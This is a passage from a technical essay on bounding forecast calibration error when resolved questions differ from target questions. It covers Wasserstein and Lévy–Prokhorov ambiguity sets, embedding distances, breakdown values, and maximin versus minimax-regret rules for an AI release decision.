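$$\sup_{W(Q,S)\le\rho}E_Q[h]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+E_S\Big[\sup_{z}\big(h(z)-\gamma\,d(X,z)\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a penalty per unit of distance. An adversary moves each resolved question $X$ to the point $z$ where $h$ minus the penalty for the move is highest, and the formula finds the $\gamma$ at which the adversary's moves just reach the limit $\rho$. Blanchet and Murthy proved this duality in 2019, and *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) uses it to study extreme losses.

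Their result is discouraging for anyone worried about rare catastrophes. Suppose a reference model gives an accident with more than $x$ deaths a probability of $x^{-3}$, which is one in a billion for 1,000 deaths. Within a ball of radius only 0.1 deaths, the worst-case probability is about one in 10,000, because shifting one ten-thousandth of the probability mass up by about 1,000 deaths changes the distribution by a distance of 0.1. If the reference probability were $x^{-5}$, the worst case would still be about one in 10,000, because the bound depends on the radius and the choice of distance and hardly at all on the data.

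### A calibration error without jumps

The Kantorovich–Rubinstein inequality does not apply to the calibration error we have used so far, because a tiny change in the forecasts can make that error jump. Suppose half of the questions are of a kind that never comes true, the other half are of a very different kind that always does, and the forecaster gives 50% to all of them, which is perfectly calibrated. If slightly different target questions lead the forecaster to give 49.9% to the first kind and 50.1% to the second, the calibration error rises from 0 to 0.499, even though the forecasts have become slightly more accurate. Wider bins don't solve the problem, because forecasts can still cross the edge of a bin.

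The *smooth calibration error* avoids these jumps. It is

$$smCE_T=\sup_{w}\;E_T\big[w(p(X))\,(\mu(X)-p(X))\big],$$

where $w$ ranges over all functions with values between $-1$ and $1$ that change by at most $|v-v'|$ between forecasts $v$ and $v'$. The ordinary calibration error would let $w$ be $1$ in every bin where the forecast is too low and $-1$ in every bin where it is too high. The smooth version doesn't allow $w$ to switch between nearby forecasts. In the example, $w$ can differ by at most 0.002 between 49.9% and 50.1%, so the smooth error is only $0.5\times0.499\times0.002\approx0.0005$.

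*Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (Qiao, 2026) credits this measure to Kakade and Foster (2008). A linear program computes it, and estimating it to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ resolved questions. A more direct measure is the smallest average change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated, which is 0.001 in the example. But Qiao proves that computing this distance exactly is NP-hard in general, and that the number of samples needed to estimate it grows with the number of distinct questions.

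The smooth error is never larger than the ordinary one, so a small smooth error is a weaker guarantee. How much weaker depends on the spacing of the forecasts. If any two forecast values are at least $s$ apart, $w$ can be $s/2$ or $-s/2$ at each of them in any pattern, which gives

$$\frac{s}{2}\,CE_T\;\le\;smCE_T\;\le\;CE_T .$$

In the running example with forecasts of 5%, 40% and 90%, $s$ is 0.35, so the ordinary error is at most 5.7 times the smooth one. On the supported questions, with the bins weighted by their target shares, the ordinary error is 0.026 and the smooth error is 0.0086. For a forecaster who uses every whole percentage, the bound is 200 times the smooth error. If every question gets the same forecast, the two errors are equal.

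### The transfer bound

We can now bound the target's smooth error using the source's. Assume that $\mu$ is the same function on both and has Lipschitz constant $L$, and that the forecast $p(x)$ changes by at most $L_p$ per unit of distance. For a fixed $w$, let $h_w(x)=w(p(x))\,(\mu(x)-p(x))$. Then

$$|h_w(x)-h_w(x')|\le|w(p(x))|\,\big|(\mu(x)-p(x))-(\mu(x')-p(x'))\big|$$

$$\qquad\qquad+\;|w(p(x))-w(p(x'))|\,|\mu(x')-p(x')| .$$

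Since $w$ is at most 1 in size, the top line is at most $(L+L_p)\,d(x,x')$. The gap $\mu-p$ is also at most 1 in size, so the bottom line is at most $L_p\,d(x,x')$. The function $h_w$ therefore changes by at most $2L_p+L$ per unit of distance, and the Kantorovich–Rubinstein inequality gives

$$E_T[h_w]\le E_S[h_w]+(2L_p+L)\,W(S,T).$$

This holds for every $w$, so

$$smCE_T\le smCE_S+(2L_p+L)\,W(S,T).$$

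If both constants are 1, a distance of 0.05 adds 0.15 to the source's error. A distance of 0.4 adds 1.2, which makes the bound vacuous because the smooth error can't exceed 1.

The bound is much tighter when the forecasts hardly vary. In the example of 1,000 AI deployments, every forecast is 3%, so $L_p=0$. If the supported deployments have the same mix as the resolved ones and the other 400 are at distance $d$, then $W=0.4d$. With $L d=0.1$, the bound is $0.4\times0.1=0.04$, the same as the bound from the smoothness envelopes.

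For other forecasters, one can investigate $L_p$ by asking similar questions and comparing the answers, whereas checking $L$ requires outcomes. The comparison may show that $L_p$ is large. For example, if a trivial rewording moves a language model's forecast by ten points, $L_p$ is large under any distance that treats the two wordings as close.

Kumar and colleagues faced the same problem with image classifiers, because the Lipschitz constants of deep networks are extremely large. They added random noise to each input before passing it to the network. Nearby inputs then produce overlapping sets of noisy inputs, so the expected accuracy can't change quickly. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, a Wasserstein shift of $\epsilon$ changes the accuracy by at most $\mathrm{erf}(\epsilon/(2\sqrt2\,\sigma))$, where erf is the error function. A shift of $0.1\sigma$ can lower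 accuracy by as much as 4 percentage points, and a shift of $\sigma$ by as much as 38.

The same argument works for forecasts. If we average a forecaster's answers over such noise in the features, the averaged forecast has $L_p\le1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})\approx0.4/\sigma$, however erratic the original was. But this produces a new forecaster rather than reducing $L$, so we have to measure the source error again.

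In experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Kumar and colleagues certified an accuracy of 87.1% under colour shifts of any size. For this result, the noise they used was to pick one colour channel at random. This probably works because their colour shift only rescales the channels, and they rescale the result so that its brightest value is 1, which removes the shift from a single channel. The certificate covers only recoloured versions of source images, because Kumar and colleagues set the distance to any other image to infinity.

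### One number or the whole map

The smoothness envelopes use the distance from each target question to the resolved ones, while the transfer bound uses only the total $W$. The average distance from a target question to the support of $S$ is at most $W$, because any transport plan must move the probability at each target question from somewhere in that support.

The average distance to the support can be much smaller than $W$. In the earlier example of short- and long-horizon questions, this average is zero because every target question is supported. But turning $S$ into $T$ means moving half of the probability from short to long, so $W$ is half the distance between the two kinds. If $L$ is just large enough to permit frequencies of 20% and 60%, the transfer bound allows any error up to 0.20 for the forecaster who answers 30% to everything, whereas reweighting gives the exact error.

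One can combine the two methods by reweighting the resolved questions before transporting them. The weights that minimize $W$ assign each target question's probability to its nearest resolved question, so $W$ equals the average distance between them. But if many target questions share the same few neighbours, those neighbours get very large weights, and the estimate of the source error becomes noisy.

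The transfer bound has a statistical advantage over the envelopes because the amount of data needed to estimate the source's smooth error doesn't depend on the number of features. However, estimating $W$ takes more data as the number of features grows. As Li and colleagues note, the distance between a sample of size $n$ and its own distribution shrinks only at the rate $n^{-1/J}$ when there are $J>2$ features. For 10,000 questions and 20 features, that factor is 0.63. On average, the distance between two samples is no smaller than the distance between the distributions they come from, so the estimate of $W$ errs on the safe side.

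### Balls over questions and answers

So far we have varied only the distribution of questions and limited the answers by assuming that $\mu$ is smooth. We can instead use one Wasserstein ball of joint distributions over questions and answers. To define it, let the distance between $(x,y)$ and $(x',y')$ be $d(x,x')+c\,|y-y'|$.

The dual formula then gives a very simple worst case for the overall rate of "yes". Let $\bar\mu$ be the rate on resolved questions. With $h(x,y)=y$, a "yes" stays as it is, and a "no" is worth changing only if the price $\gamma c$ is below 1. The formula becomes

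$$\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\big\{\gamma\rho+\bar\mu+(1-\bar\mu)\max(0,\,1-\gamma c)\big\}=\min\Big\{1,\;\bar\mu+\frac{\rho}{c}\Big\}.$$

The adversary changes answers without moving any questions, so this bound depends on the cost $c$ and not on the distance between questions. The table applies this to the 1,000 AI deployments, with a 3% rate of harm among resolved deployments and the 400 unsupported ones at distance 0.1. In world B, harm follows all 400, so the radius must be at least $0.4\times0.1+0.388\,c$ to include that world.

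| Cost $c$ of changing an answer | Highest rate of harm with $\rho=0.05$ | Radius needed to include world B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 1.98 |
| Infinite | 0.03 | None is large enough |

Kumar and colleagues use the infinite cost, which makes sense for photographs because tinting a photo of a frog doesn't change its label. For forecasts, it would mean assuming that the target has exactly the same overall rate of "yes" as the resolved questions.

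A joint ball also gives a transfer bound for the smooth calibration error. The function $w(p(x))\,(y-p(x))$ changes by at most 1 when the answer changes and by at most $2L_p$ per unit of distance between questions, so

$$smCE_T\le smCE_S+\max\big(2L_p,\,1/c\big)\,\rho .$$

This bound holds even if $\mu$ isn't smooth or differs between source and target. But $\rho$ now has to cover the difference between resolved answers and answers nobody has seen, so we can't compute it from a list of target questions.

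Researchers can compute it when they have outcomes on both sides. Kimura and Tamano (2026), in *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, want to add patients from an old clinical trial to a new one without creating false positives. They set $c=1$, so the average outcomes of the two trials can differ by at most $\rho$, or by less if a rate would otherwise fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Their test subtracts the largest bias this allows, and they choose the amount of borrowing that maximizes worst-case power.

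In simulations with 200 new and 500 old patients, the radius was 1.5 times the estimated distance between the trials. When the two populations matched, borrowing raised the chance of detecting a real effect from 40% to 77%. When covariates and treatment effects differed, pooling the data produced false positives in up to 100% of runs, while borrowing with this radius produced them in at most 2.7%, close to the intended 2.5%.

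They also applied the method to two trials in colorectal cancer. Tumours shrank in 12.8% of control patients in the new trial and 36.7% in the old one.

| Radius | Old patients borrowed (effective number) | Estimated treatment effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 294 | 0.065 |
| 0.05 | 12 | 0.150 |
| 0.10 or more | 0 | 0.156 |

Kimura and Tamano seem wrong to say that the analysis with radius 0 strikes "an optimal balance between efficiency and validity". A radius of 0 assumes that control patients in the two trials have the same distribution, but their response rates differ by 0.239, far more than chance would explain. The distance between the trials is at least the difference in rates, by the Kantorovich–Rubinstein inequality, so the data are inconsistent with any radius well below 0.239. With a radius near 0.239 or larger, the method borrows nothing. For unresolved forecasting questions, we would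 have no second rate with which to detect the mistake.

### A few very distant questions

Wasserstein distance is an average, so a few very distant questions can dominate it. Suppose the optimal transport plan moves 95% of the probability by 0.02 and the other 5% by 10. Then $W\approx0.52$, and with both constants equal to 1, the transfer bound adds about 1.56, which makes it vacuous even though nearly all target questions closely resemble resolved ones.

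A *Lévy–Prokhorov set* treats the distant questions separately. It contains every distribution that we can reach from $S$ by moving each piece of probability by at most $\epsilon$, except for a share $\kappa$ that may move any distance. With $\epsilon=0$, it is a total variation ball. Since $w(p)(\mu-p)$ always lies between $-1$ and $1$, a question that moves arbitrarily far can change it by at most 2, and the argument behind the transfer bound gives

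$$smCE_T\le smCE_S+(2L_p+L)\,\epsilon+2\kappa .$$

In the example, $\epsilon=0.02$ and $\kappa=0.05$ add only 0.16. The share $\kappa$ plays much the same role as $\lambda$ did in the bound without assumptions, and $\epsilon$ covers the questions that have close neighbours.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses these sets for conformal prediction. The method scores each case by how badly the model did on it, for example one minus the probability it gave to the correct label. A threshold on the scores determines which labels go into the prediction set. To allow for a shift in the scores, the method sets the threshold to cover an extra share $\kappa$ of the resolved cases and raises it by $\epsilon$. With $\kappa=0$, the ambiguity set limits the largest move (the "$\infty$-Wasserstein" distance)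 instead of the average one.

An image classifier was calibrated on 1,000 clean photographs and tested on corrupted ones, with prediction sets meant to include the correct label 90% of the time. Without a correction, coverage fell to 87% under the mildest Gaussian noise and 50% under the strongest. The table shows the results for the mildest motion blur. The "robust optimization" method adds 0.02 to the radius to account for sampling error.

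| Method | Allowance for shift | Average coverage | Median set size (of 1,000 labels) | Trials in which every label qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | 87.4% | 1.8 | 0% |
| Conformal, limit on largest move | $\epsilon=0.008$ | 94.8% | 4.4 | 3% |
| Conformal, Lévy–Prokhorov | $\epsilon=0.002$, $\kappa=0.02$ | 96.0% | 6.8 | 0% |
| Robust optimization, Lévy–Prokhorov | $\epsilon=0.002$, $\kappa=0.02$ | 96.7% | 10.7 | 34% |

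A prediction set containing every label is certain to include the correct one, but it is useless. The scores can't exceed 1, so adding a fixed amount to a threshold that is already near 1 makes the set include every label. This can happen without any shift. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a radius of only 0.003 produced sets containing all four in 16% of trials.

Distances in metres have no such upper limit. Long and colleagues calibrated a simple predictor of vehicle positions on cars driving straight and tested it on turning cars. A circle with a radius of 20.3 metres contained the true position only 67% of the time. Allowing for moves of up to 8 metres increased the radius to 31.1 metres and raised coverage to 92%.

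All of these corrections take the size of the shift as an input, so none is free of assumptions, as Long and colleagues acknowledge. For the corrupted photographs, they chose the Lévy–Prokhorov allowance so that a related method reached 90% coverage at the mildest severity. They could check that coverage only because they had the correct labels for the corrupted images.

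## Choosing the distance, the constants and the radius

Researchers could tune the allowance for corrupted photographs because they had the correct labels. For questions that never resolve, someone has to choose $L$, $\Lambda$ or $\rho$ without labels, and that choice can affect the bound more than the resolved data do. In the running example with forecasts of 5%, 40% and 90%, increasing $Ld$ from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the upper bound on calibration error from 0.070 to 0.182.

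### What resolved questions can refute

Resolved questions set a minimum for $L$, which is the steepest change in $\mu$ between any two supported questions:

$$L_S=\sup_{x,x'\notin Z}\frac{|\mu(x)-\mu(x')|}{d(x,x')}.$$

Suppose two kinds of question are 0.5 apart, and 200 questions of each kind have resolved, 10% of them "yes" for one kind and 30% for the other. The difference of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.039. With 95% confidence, then, the true difference is at least 0.136 and $L$ is at least $0.136/0.5 \approx 0.27$, which rules out $L=0.2$.

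But resolved questions set no useful maximum for $L$. For any $L\ge L_S$, some function fits the resolved data and obeys the limit everywhere (the envelopes are examples). Other functions fit the same data but change much faster off the support, as in world B. In the example, $L=0.5$ passes the test, but the test covers only pairs of supported questions, and we need $L$ for the unsupported ones.

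Resolved answers may not give us a minimum for an odds-ratio or likelihood-ratio limit. If the limit applies only to unsupported questions, no resolved answer can contradict it.

When an unrecorded trait causes such a shift, like the gene in the earlier drug example, Asiaee and colleagues split the shift into two factors. If the trait's effect is linear, the frequency shifts by the effect times the difference in the trait's average between the two groups. For example, long-term memory might raise an AI system's rate of harm by 20 percentage points. If 10% of the supported deployments and 60% of the unsupported ones have it, the rate shifts by $0.2\times0.5=0.10$. The observed data generally identify neither factor, as they note, but people who know the systems may find it easier to argue about these two numbers than about $\Lambda$.

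### The distance between two questions

Only the product $L\,d(x,x')$ enters the smoothness bounds, so doubling every distance and halving $L$ leaves them unchanged. The choice of distance matters because it determines which questions count as close. Embedding distance is convenient for text, but embeddings mostly reflect topic and wording, and a small change in wording can reverse the answer.

*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) tests for what it calls negation blindness. It compares the similarity between "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and a paraphrase with the similarity between that sentence and its negation. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) reports an example of the problem with GTE-large, a widely used embedding model. Among the sentences compared, the negation of a reference answer was the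 second most similar to that answer, behind only the conclusion written by a language model.

Embedding distance also handles changed thresholds poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differ only in a number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. They checked which answer's embedding was closer to the question's. Averaged over 13 models and 18 number formats, the correct answer was closer 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Models built on large language models did better than older ones (56% against 51%), and the best single result was 74%, for numbers like 0.8. The average for four-digit integers was at chance.

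This evidence is indirect for forecasting because the texts are synthetic and the test compares questions with answers instead of with other questions. Deng and colleagues also left out date comparisons because they are more complex, but deadlines are probably the most common difference between forecasting questions.

The embedding may contain the relevant information even when the distance doesn't reflect it. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studies the text embeddings of models that match images with captions. Adding "not" to a concept moved its embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts (an average cosine of 0.62). The paper concludes that the failure comes from how similarity is calculated from the embeddings. A different distance could give more weight to the negation direction. Another option is an encoder fine-tuned on negations, such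 as those compared in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), though it might not help with thresholds or dates.

To see what a single bad pair does to $L$, take that 31% as the distance between a question and its negation, with embeddings of length 1. If questions of some kind come true 3% of the time, their negations come true 97% of the time. The smoothness assumption then requires

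$$L\ge\frac{0.97-0.03}{0.31}\approx3.03 .$$

With $L=3.03$, supported questions put no limit on anything farther away than $1/L\approx0.33$, which is barely farther than the negation. We need no resolved answers to establish this, because it follows from the logic of negation.

(The calculation uses ordinary Euclidean distance. People often use cosine distance for embeddings, but for vectors of length 1 it is half the square of the Euclidean distance, so it violates the triangle inequality and the closed form for the envelopes no longer applies.)

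### Rewriting questions in a standard form

A better approach is to rewrite the questions in a standard form before measuring any distance. The form could have separate fields for the event, threshold, deadline and place, with every question worded so that "yes" means the event happens. A negated question then becomes the original question with the answer reversed. Only the description of the event needs an embedding.

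Suppose 2% of deployments lead to an accident with at least 10 deaths and 0.1% lead to one with at least 1,000. If the embeddings of the two questions are 0.02 apart, $L$ must be at least 0.95. If the distance instead counts each factor of ten in the threshold as one unit, the questions are two units apart and $L$ only has to be at least 0.0095. Separate fields also let the computer compare the thresholds, which it must do to apply the order restrictions from earlier.

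Standard wording may also help with embedding the event, because the same question can get a different embedding when it is worded differently. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, the strength of the negation signal depended on the phrase, with an alignment of 0.65 for "not a X" and 0.53 for "no X".

A language model that rewrites a question may introduce errors by changing what counts as "yes", for instance by dropping a requirement that an outage last at least four hours. Even after the rewriting, someone has to decide how much distance a tenfold change in the threshold adds compared with a change of topic.

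The calibration bins should keep the original forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 100 questions, of which 20 come true, and 90% to 100 negated questions, all of which come true. The gap between the forecast and the observed frequency is 0.10 in both bins. If we reverse the negated questions, their forecast becomes 10% and none of them comes true. The merged bin has 200 questions with a forecast of 10%, of which 20 come true, so the calibration error is zero, although the forecaster hasn't improved.

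### Estimating the constant from supported pairs

Once a distance is chosen, the most obvious method is to estimate $L_S$ and use it everywhere. The estimate is noisy, and taking the steepest of many pairs biases it upward. Suppose ten kinds of question all resolve yes 20% of the time, each pair of kinds is one unit apart, and 100 questions of each kind have resolved. The largest observed difference will average about 0.12, so the estimate of $L$ will too, even though $\mu$ is the same for all ten kinds. Fitting a smooth model first reduces the noise but can flatten real slopes, as probably happened in the yeast experiment.

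Setting the slope too low is the worse error. In the earlier example where the frequency of "yes" rose with the time horizon, the steepest supported slope, 0.015 per month, gave an upper limit at 24 months that was too low if the curve continues.

Sometimes the data limit some of the missing answers, and no one has to choose a number. Rambachan and colleagues show how to get such a limit when cases are randomly assigned to decision-makers. Suppose a company assigns AI deployments at random to two auditors. The strict auditor investigates 90% of her cases and finds harm in 3% of her total, so the overall rate of harm is between 3% and 13%. The lenient auditor investigates half of his cases and finds harm in 1% of his total. Apart from sampling error, his cases have the same overall rate as hers, so harm followed in 4% to 24% of the cases he didn't investigate. This method works only if someone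 could have investigated the cases with missing answers.

### Benchmarking against known groups

We can measure how much calibration, or the frequency of "yes", changes between groups of resolved questions, instead of measuring slopes. If the largest change between past groups was five percentage points, we might allow for a change of five or ten points for questions outside the support.

Image classification can indicate how large such changes are, because researchers have labels for both the images they calibrate on and the images they test on. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, calibrated neural networks on one collection of images and tested them on another. The forecast is the network's confidence in its chosen label, and "yes" means the label is correct.

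| Source | Target | Calibration error on source | Calibration error on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two collections of digits (USPS, SVHN) | A third (MNIST) | 1.54% | 16.2% |
| Paintings, cartoons and sketches | Photographs | 3.84% | 22.3% |
| ImageNet photographs | Sketches of the same 1,000 classes | 1.47% | 55.8% |

The first source figure is a little suspicious. It is identical, down to the standard deviation of 0.04, to the error that Dong and colleagues report elsewhere for the same network after calibration with labels from MNIST, the target. The match may be a coincidence, or they may have entered the wrong number. Either way, the error on the target is about ten times what calibration with MNIST labels achieves.

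Language models forecasting world events may lose either more calibration or less than these networks do. But given these figures, an allowance of one or two percentage points is probably not cautious for a large change of domain.

Results from Dong and colleagues also show that error estimates based on benchmarks can be too low. In another experiment on digits, they held out each of the three collections in turn and measured the error of uncalibrated networks on it. LeNet-5's error was 27.3% on MNIST and 22.9% on USPS, which both contain handwritten digits, but 61.9% on SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers. An analyst who had seen only the first two results and doubled the larger one for safety would have allowed for an error of up to 54.6%. For DenseNet40, the same rule would have allowed for up to 46.8%, but the actual error on SVHN was 80.8%.

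The groups also consist entirely of questions that resolved, unlike the target. If the target differs from the groups more than they differ from each other, the benchmark is too small. An analyst who chooses the groups after seeing the results can make the benchmark almost any size.

### Hiding a region of resolved questions

A more direct test is to hide the answers in one region, compute the bound from the rest and check whether the bound contains the frequency in the hidden region. The hidden region should be about as far from the remaining questions as the real target is from the resolved ones. One has to report the bound's width along with its coverage, since the interval from 0 to 1 always contains the frequency.

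In the horizon example, we can hide all questions with horizons above 6 months. The frequency at 6 months is 0.065, and the steepest slope up to that point gives an estimate of $L=0.010$. The upper limit at 12 months is then $0.065+6\times0.010=0.125$. The actual frequency there is 0.14, so the method's bound fails. Covering the hidden region requires $L=0.0125$, which is 1.25 times the estimate.

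Multiplying the slope from the full range by the same factor gives $L=0.01875$ and an upper limit of 0.365 at 24 months, which is still too low if the curve continues to 0.38. The slope increases throughout, so the correction we learn from shorter horizons is too small for longer ones.

With many regions, we can hide each in turn and record the smallest $L$ that would have covered it. We then assume that the target is no more unusual than the $k$ hidden regions, meaning that each of the $k+1$ regions was equally likely to need the largest $L$. If so, the chance that the target needs a larger $L$ than all the hidden regions is at most $1/(k+1)$. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 hidden regions, which must be distinct enough to count separately, so nineteen slices of the same election would not be enough. When the target consists of questions without precedent, the assumption we have most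 reason to doubt is that it is no more unusual than the hidden regions.

### Reporting the breakdown value

Instead of defending one constant, an analyst can report the value at which the conclusion stops holding. Take the 1,000 AI deployments, all with a forecast of 3%, and the conclusion that the calibration error is at most 0.05. The 600 supported deployments contribute no error, so the conclusion holds as long as the other 400 lead to harm at most 15.5% of the time. The same breakdown point looks different in each of the earlier models:

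| Limit on the unsupported rate of harm | Breakdown value |
|---|---|
| Smoothness, $Ld$ | 0.125 |
| Likelihood ratio, $\Lambda$ | 5.2 |
| Odds ratio | 5.9 |
| KL divergence from the supported rate | 0.138 |

An odds ratio of 5.9 and a KL divergence of 0.138 describe the same rate of harm, though the first sounds like a lot of room for error and the second sounds like very little. An analyst could pick whichever sounds better, so it makes sense to state the frequency itself when there is only one bin. With several bins, a single frequency isn't enough, because different combinations of errors can make the conclusion fail. In the running example, the corresponding breakdown value was $Ld\approx0.046$.

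Rambachan and colleagues recommend reporting the breakdown value so that readers can judge whether it is plausible, but that judgement is still difficult. A breakdown value is not the probability that the conclusion is false. It also depends on the conclusion, so relaxing the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.10 doubles the value of $Ld$ in the table without any new evidence. Benchmarks can help readers judge plausibility. All three target errors in the image experiments were larger than 12.5 percentage points, so a change of that size in the unsupported deployments would not be extraordinary.

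### Whether observed shift predicts unobserved shift

Benchmarks would be more useful if the size of a visible shift helped us estimate the size of the hidden one. *Beyond reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2025) presents evidence that it often does, from social science replication projects in which many sites run the same experiment on different people. If we reweight the participants at one site to match the recorded features of those at another, the remaining difference in results measures how much the answers changed, which the paper calls the conditional shift.

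An earlier version, *Beyond Reweighting* (2024), covers 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. Reweighting often left substantial differences between sites, so covariate shift alone didn't explain them. But after Jin and colleagues standardized both shifts, the ratio of the conditional shift to the covariate shift was usually no more than 1. They used this pattern to build intervals for the result at a new site. Intervals based on the worst case in a KL ball also contained the results at new sites, but were much wider.

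The proposed explanation is that many small, unrelated influences distinguish one site from another. Divide all combinations of features and answers into $J$ equally likely cells, and multiply the probability of each cell by an independent random weight with mean 1 and variance $V$. (The weights are then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.) Under some regularity conditions, as Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, show, the average of any fixed function $f$ then changes by an approximately normal amount with mean zero and variance

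$$\delta^2\,\mathrm{Var}_S(f),\qquad \delta^2=\frac{V}{J}.$$

The same $\delta$ applies to functions of the features and of the answers, so we can estimate it from the features and use it for the answers. Suppose the feature averages typically differ between source and target by 0.2 standard deviations, after allowing for sampling error. For a harm that occurs 3% of the time, the standard deviation of the answer is 0.17, so the rate should change by less than $1.96\times0.2\times0.17\approx0.067$ in 95% of cases.

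This calculation doesn't require choosing a radius, but it depends on the shift having no preferred direction. If new deployments are more dangerous because the systems are more capable, the small influences don't cancel. Forecasters' repeated underestimates of AI progress may be another directional shift.

Jin and Rothenhäusler, who wrote the replication study with a third researcher, now allow for a systematic shift in the features as well as a random one. On three datasets with many sites each, their new estimates had smaller errors than reweighting did, and their intervals covered the truth more often where reweighting alone fell short. They describe the support from these results as partial. The systematic shift can change only the mix of observed features, so their model doesn't cover a lasting change in how the answers depend on those features.

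The model also requires overlap. Every cell gets a positive weight, and the density ratio for the systematic part is bounded, so the target can't contain a kind of question that the source lacks. For example, a feature could equal 1 for the 400 unsupported deployments and 0 for all the others. Its variance among resolved deployments is zero, so under the model its average can't change from the source to the target, but its average in the target is 0.4. The replication data cover new sites for a familiar experiment, so they provide no evidence about what ratio to expect for questions of a new kind.

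### The dispute over worst-case radii

Critics of worst-case methods say that the radius is arbitrary and the result far too pessimistic. Some evidence supports the charge of pessimism. The KL intervals in the replication data were much wider than they needed to be, and Dong and colleagues prove that a shift in the features leaves calibration unchanged whenever the questions at each confidence level have the same average frequency of "yes" in source and target.

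In one of their examples, a feature is normally distributed with mean −0.5 in the source and 0.5 in the target. The forecast and the true frequency depend only on how far the feature is from zero, so the target is a mirror image of the source and has the same calibration error. The Wasserstein distance is 1. For feature values between −2 and 2, where both curves give valid probabilities, the forecast changes by up to 1 per unit of the feature and the frequency by 0.5, so the transfer bound adds about 2.5 per unit of distance and rules out no possible calibration error.

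Defenders answer that a point estimate makes the same kind of assumption without stating it. An analyst who reweights the resolved questions and reports one number has assumed $\Lambda=1$, or a radius of zero. Rambachan and colleagues make a similar point about lending and court decisions, for which analysts often fill in missing outcomes with informal rules. Their framework turns such rules into explicit limits that a reader can dispute. Assuming a radius of zero also has a poor record, since reweighting left substantial differences between the replication sites.

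The defenders have the better argument about disclosure, but disclosing a radius doesn't justify it. If an analyst sets $\Lambda=2$ because it is a round number, readers can object to the choice but have no reason to accept it. Where overlap holds and there are many comparable groups, the critics are right to prefer the observed shifts to a round number. Outside the support, the critics' alternative doesn't work because the overlap it needs is missing, and giving a point estimate there amounts to setting the radius to zero.

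## Deciding whether a bound can support a safety decision

After choosing a limit and computing a bound, an analyst still has to check whether the bound is useful. We call a bound *informative* for a decision if the same act would be right for every value in it. Width is a poor guide to this. Suppose someone would withhold an AI system at any probability of harm above 1%. An interval from 0.02 to 0.60 is informative for them despite its width, because every value in it is above 1%. An interval from 0.009 to 0.011 is much narrower but is not informative, because it includes values on both sides of 1%.

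### A release decision

Suppose a company may release an AI system only if the probability of serious harm is below 0.01. A forecaster puts it at 0.001, but no resolved question resembles this one. Two analysts bound how far the true frequency of harm could be from the forecast.

The first bound allows additive slack of 0.05, so the frequency could be anywhere from 0 to 0.051. Some of these values are above 0.01, so the company withholds the system. The second bound allows an odds ratio of up to 10. The forecast odds are $0.001/0.999\approx0.001001$, and ten times that is 0.01001, which corresponds to a frequency of $0.01001/1.01001\approx0.0099$. Every frequency this bound allows is below 0.01, so the company releases the system.

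The first analyst would have withheld the system whatever the forecast was, since even a forecast of zero gives an upper limit of 0.05. A calibration error of 0.05 would be respectable for a weather forecaster, but at a forecast of 0.001 it allows harm to be 51 times as frequent as forecast. When an event is rare, additive slack can be much larger than the forecast itself. The analyst could release the system at a forecast of 0.001 only if the slack were below 0.009.

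Odds-ratio limits have the opposite weakness. If the forecast were 0.30 and the threshold 0.50, an additive limit of 0.05 would keep the frequency below the threshold, but an odds-ratio limit of 10 would allow a frequency as high as 0.81.

The second analyst's limit doesn't settle the decision either. The breakdown value is the odds at the threshold divided by the forecast odds, or $0.010101/0.001001\approx10.1$. A limit of 11 gives a frequency of 0.0109, which is above the threshold, so the company withholds. Any such limit is so hard to justify off the support that nobody could justify choosing 10 over 11. The analyst can tell the company that release is right only if the forecaster has underestimated the odds of harm by less than a factor of about ten.

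### When the interval contains the threshold

If the company accepts that the probability $h$ of serious harm is between 0 and 0.051, it still has to decide whether to release. Suppose serious harm counts as a loss of 1 and release has a benefit of 0.03 on the same scale. Releasing is then worth $0.03-h$ and withholding is worth 0, so releasing is better when $h$ is below 0.03. The interval contains values on both sides of 0.03.

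| Act | Value if $h=0$ | Value if $h=0.051$ | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.03 | −0.021 | −0.021 | 0.021 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

*Maximin* picks the act whose worst value is best, which is withholding. An act's *regret* is how far it falls short of the best act for the same $h$. *Minimax regret* picks the act whose largest regret is smallest, which is releasing.

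With these two acts, the company releases under minimax regret whenever the midpoint of the interval, here 0.0255, is below the benefit-to-harm ratio. At a ratio of 0.01, which corresponds to the company's original threshold, it withholds under both rules. Between 0.0255 and 0.051, it releases only under minimax regret. Above 0.051, the bound is informative and the company releases under both rules.

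It's odd for a decision to depend on the midpoint, since the data don't make the middle of an identified set more likely than its ends. Another awkward property of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody takes can change the choice. Suppose the company could also withhold the system and recall an older one built on the same design. Doing both would be worth 0.015 if $h=0.051$ and −0.05 if $h=0$. The largest regret is then 0.036 for releasing, 0.03 for withholding alone and 0.08 for doing both, so the company now withholds the system without recalling the older one.

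Maximin avoids this problem but gives almost no weight to benefits. Under maximin, the company would withhold the system at a benefit of 0.0509, even though releasing it could lose at most 0.0001 and gain as much as 0.0509. I don't think either rule is right in general. Maximin is easier to defend when the people who would bear the harm get none of the benefit.

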